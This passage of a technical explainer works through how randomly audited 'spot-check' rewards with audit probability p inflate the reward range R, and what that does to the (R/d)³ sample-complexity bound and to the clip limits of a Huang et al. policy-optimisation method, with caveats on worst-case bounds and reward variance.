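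Let R be the largest absolute reward, and let d be how far the final policy's average reward may fall short of the best possible. The number of outputs that is enough to reach this accuracy is, apart from logarithmic factors, proportional to

C · (R / d)³,

where C measures how many attempts the starting model needs on average to produce an optimal response.

If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, R is 1. At p = 0.01, spot-check rewards range from −99 to 100, so R becomes 100. With the same required accuracy, the bound becomes a million times as large. At p = 0.1, it becomes a thousand times as large.

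The same quantity sets the clip limits. Huang and colleagues choose the narrowest limits guaranteed to leave each round's best policy unclipped. With the penalty strength they recommend, these limits are e⁻² and e², or about 0.14 and 7.4, much wider than the usual 0.8 and 1.2. At R = 100 the limits stay the same only because the penalty on movement becomes a hundred times as strong. A true reward difference of 1 would then change the target odds between two outputs by about 1% per round, instead of multiplying them by 2.7. If the trainer kept the weaker penalty, the limits would have to widen to e⁻²⁰⁰ and e²⁰⁰, which is the same as having no clip.

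These figures are worst-case guarantees and do not predict how much training a run will need. The theorem does not directly cover spot checks, because its proof assumes that an output always receives the same reward, and a spot-check reward depends on whether the output is drawn for audit. That random draw adds variance roughly in proportion to 1/p, not 1/p³, so a bound based on the variance instead of the largest possible reward could be far less pessimistic.
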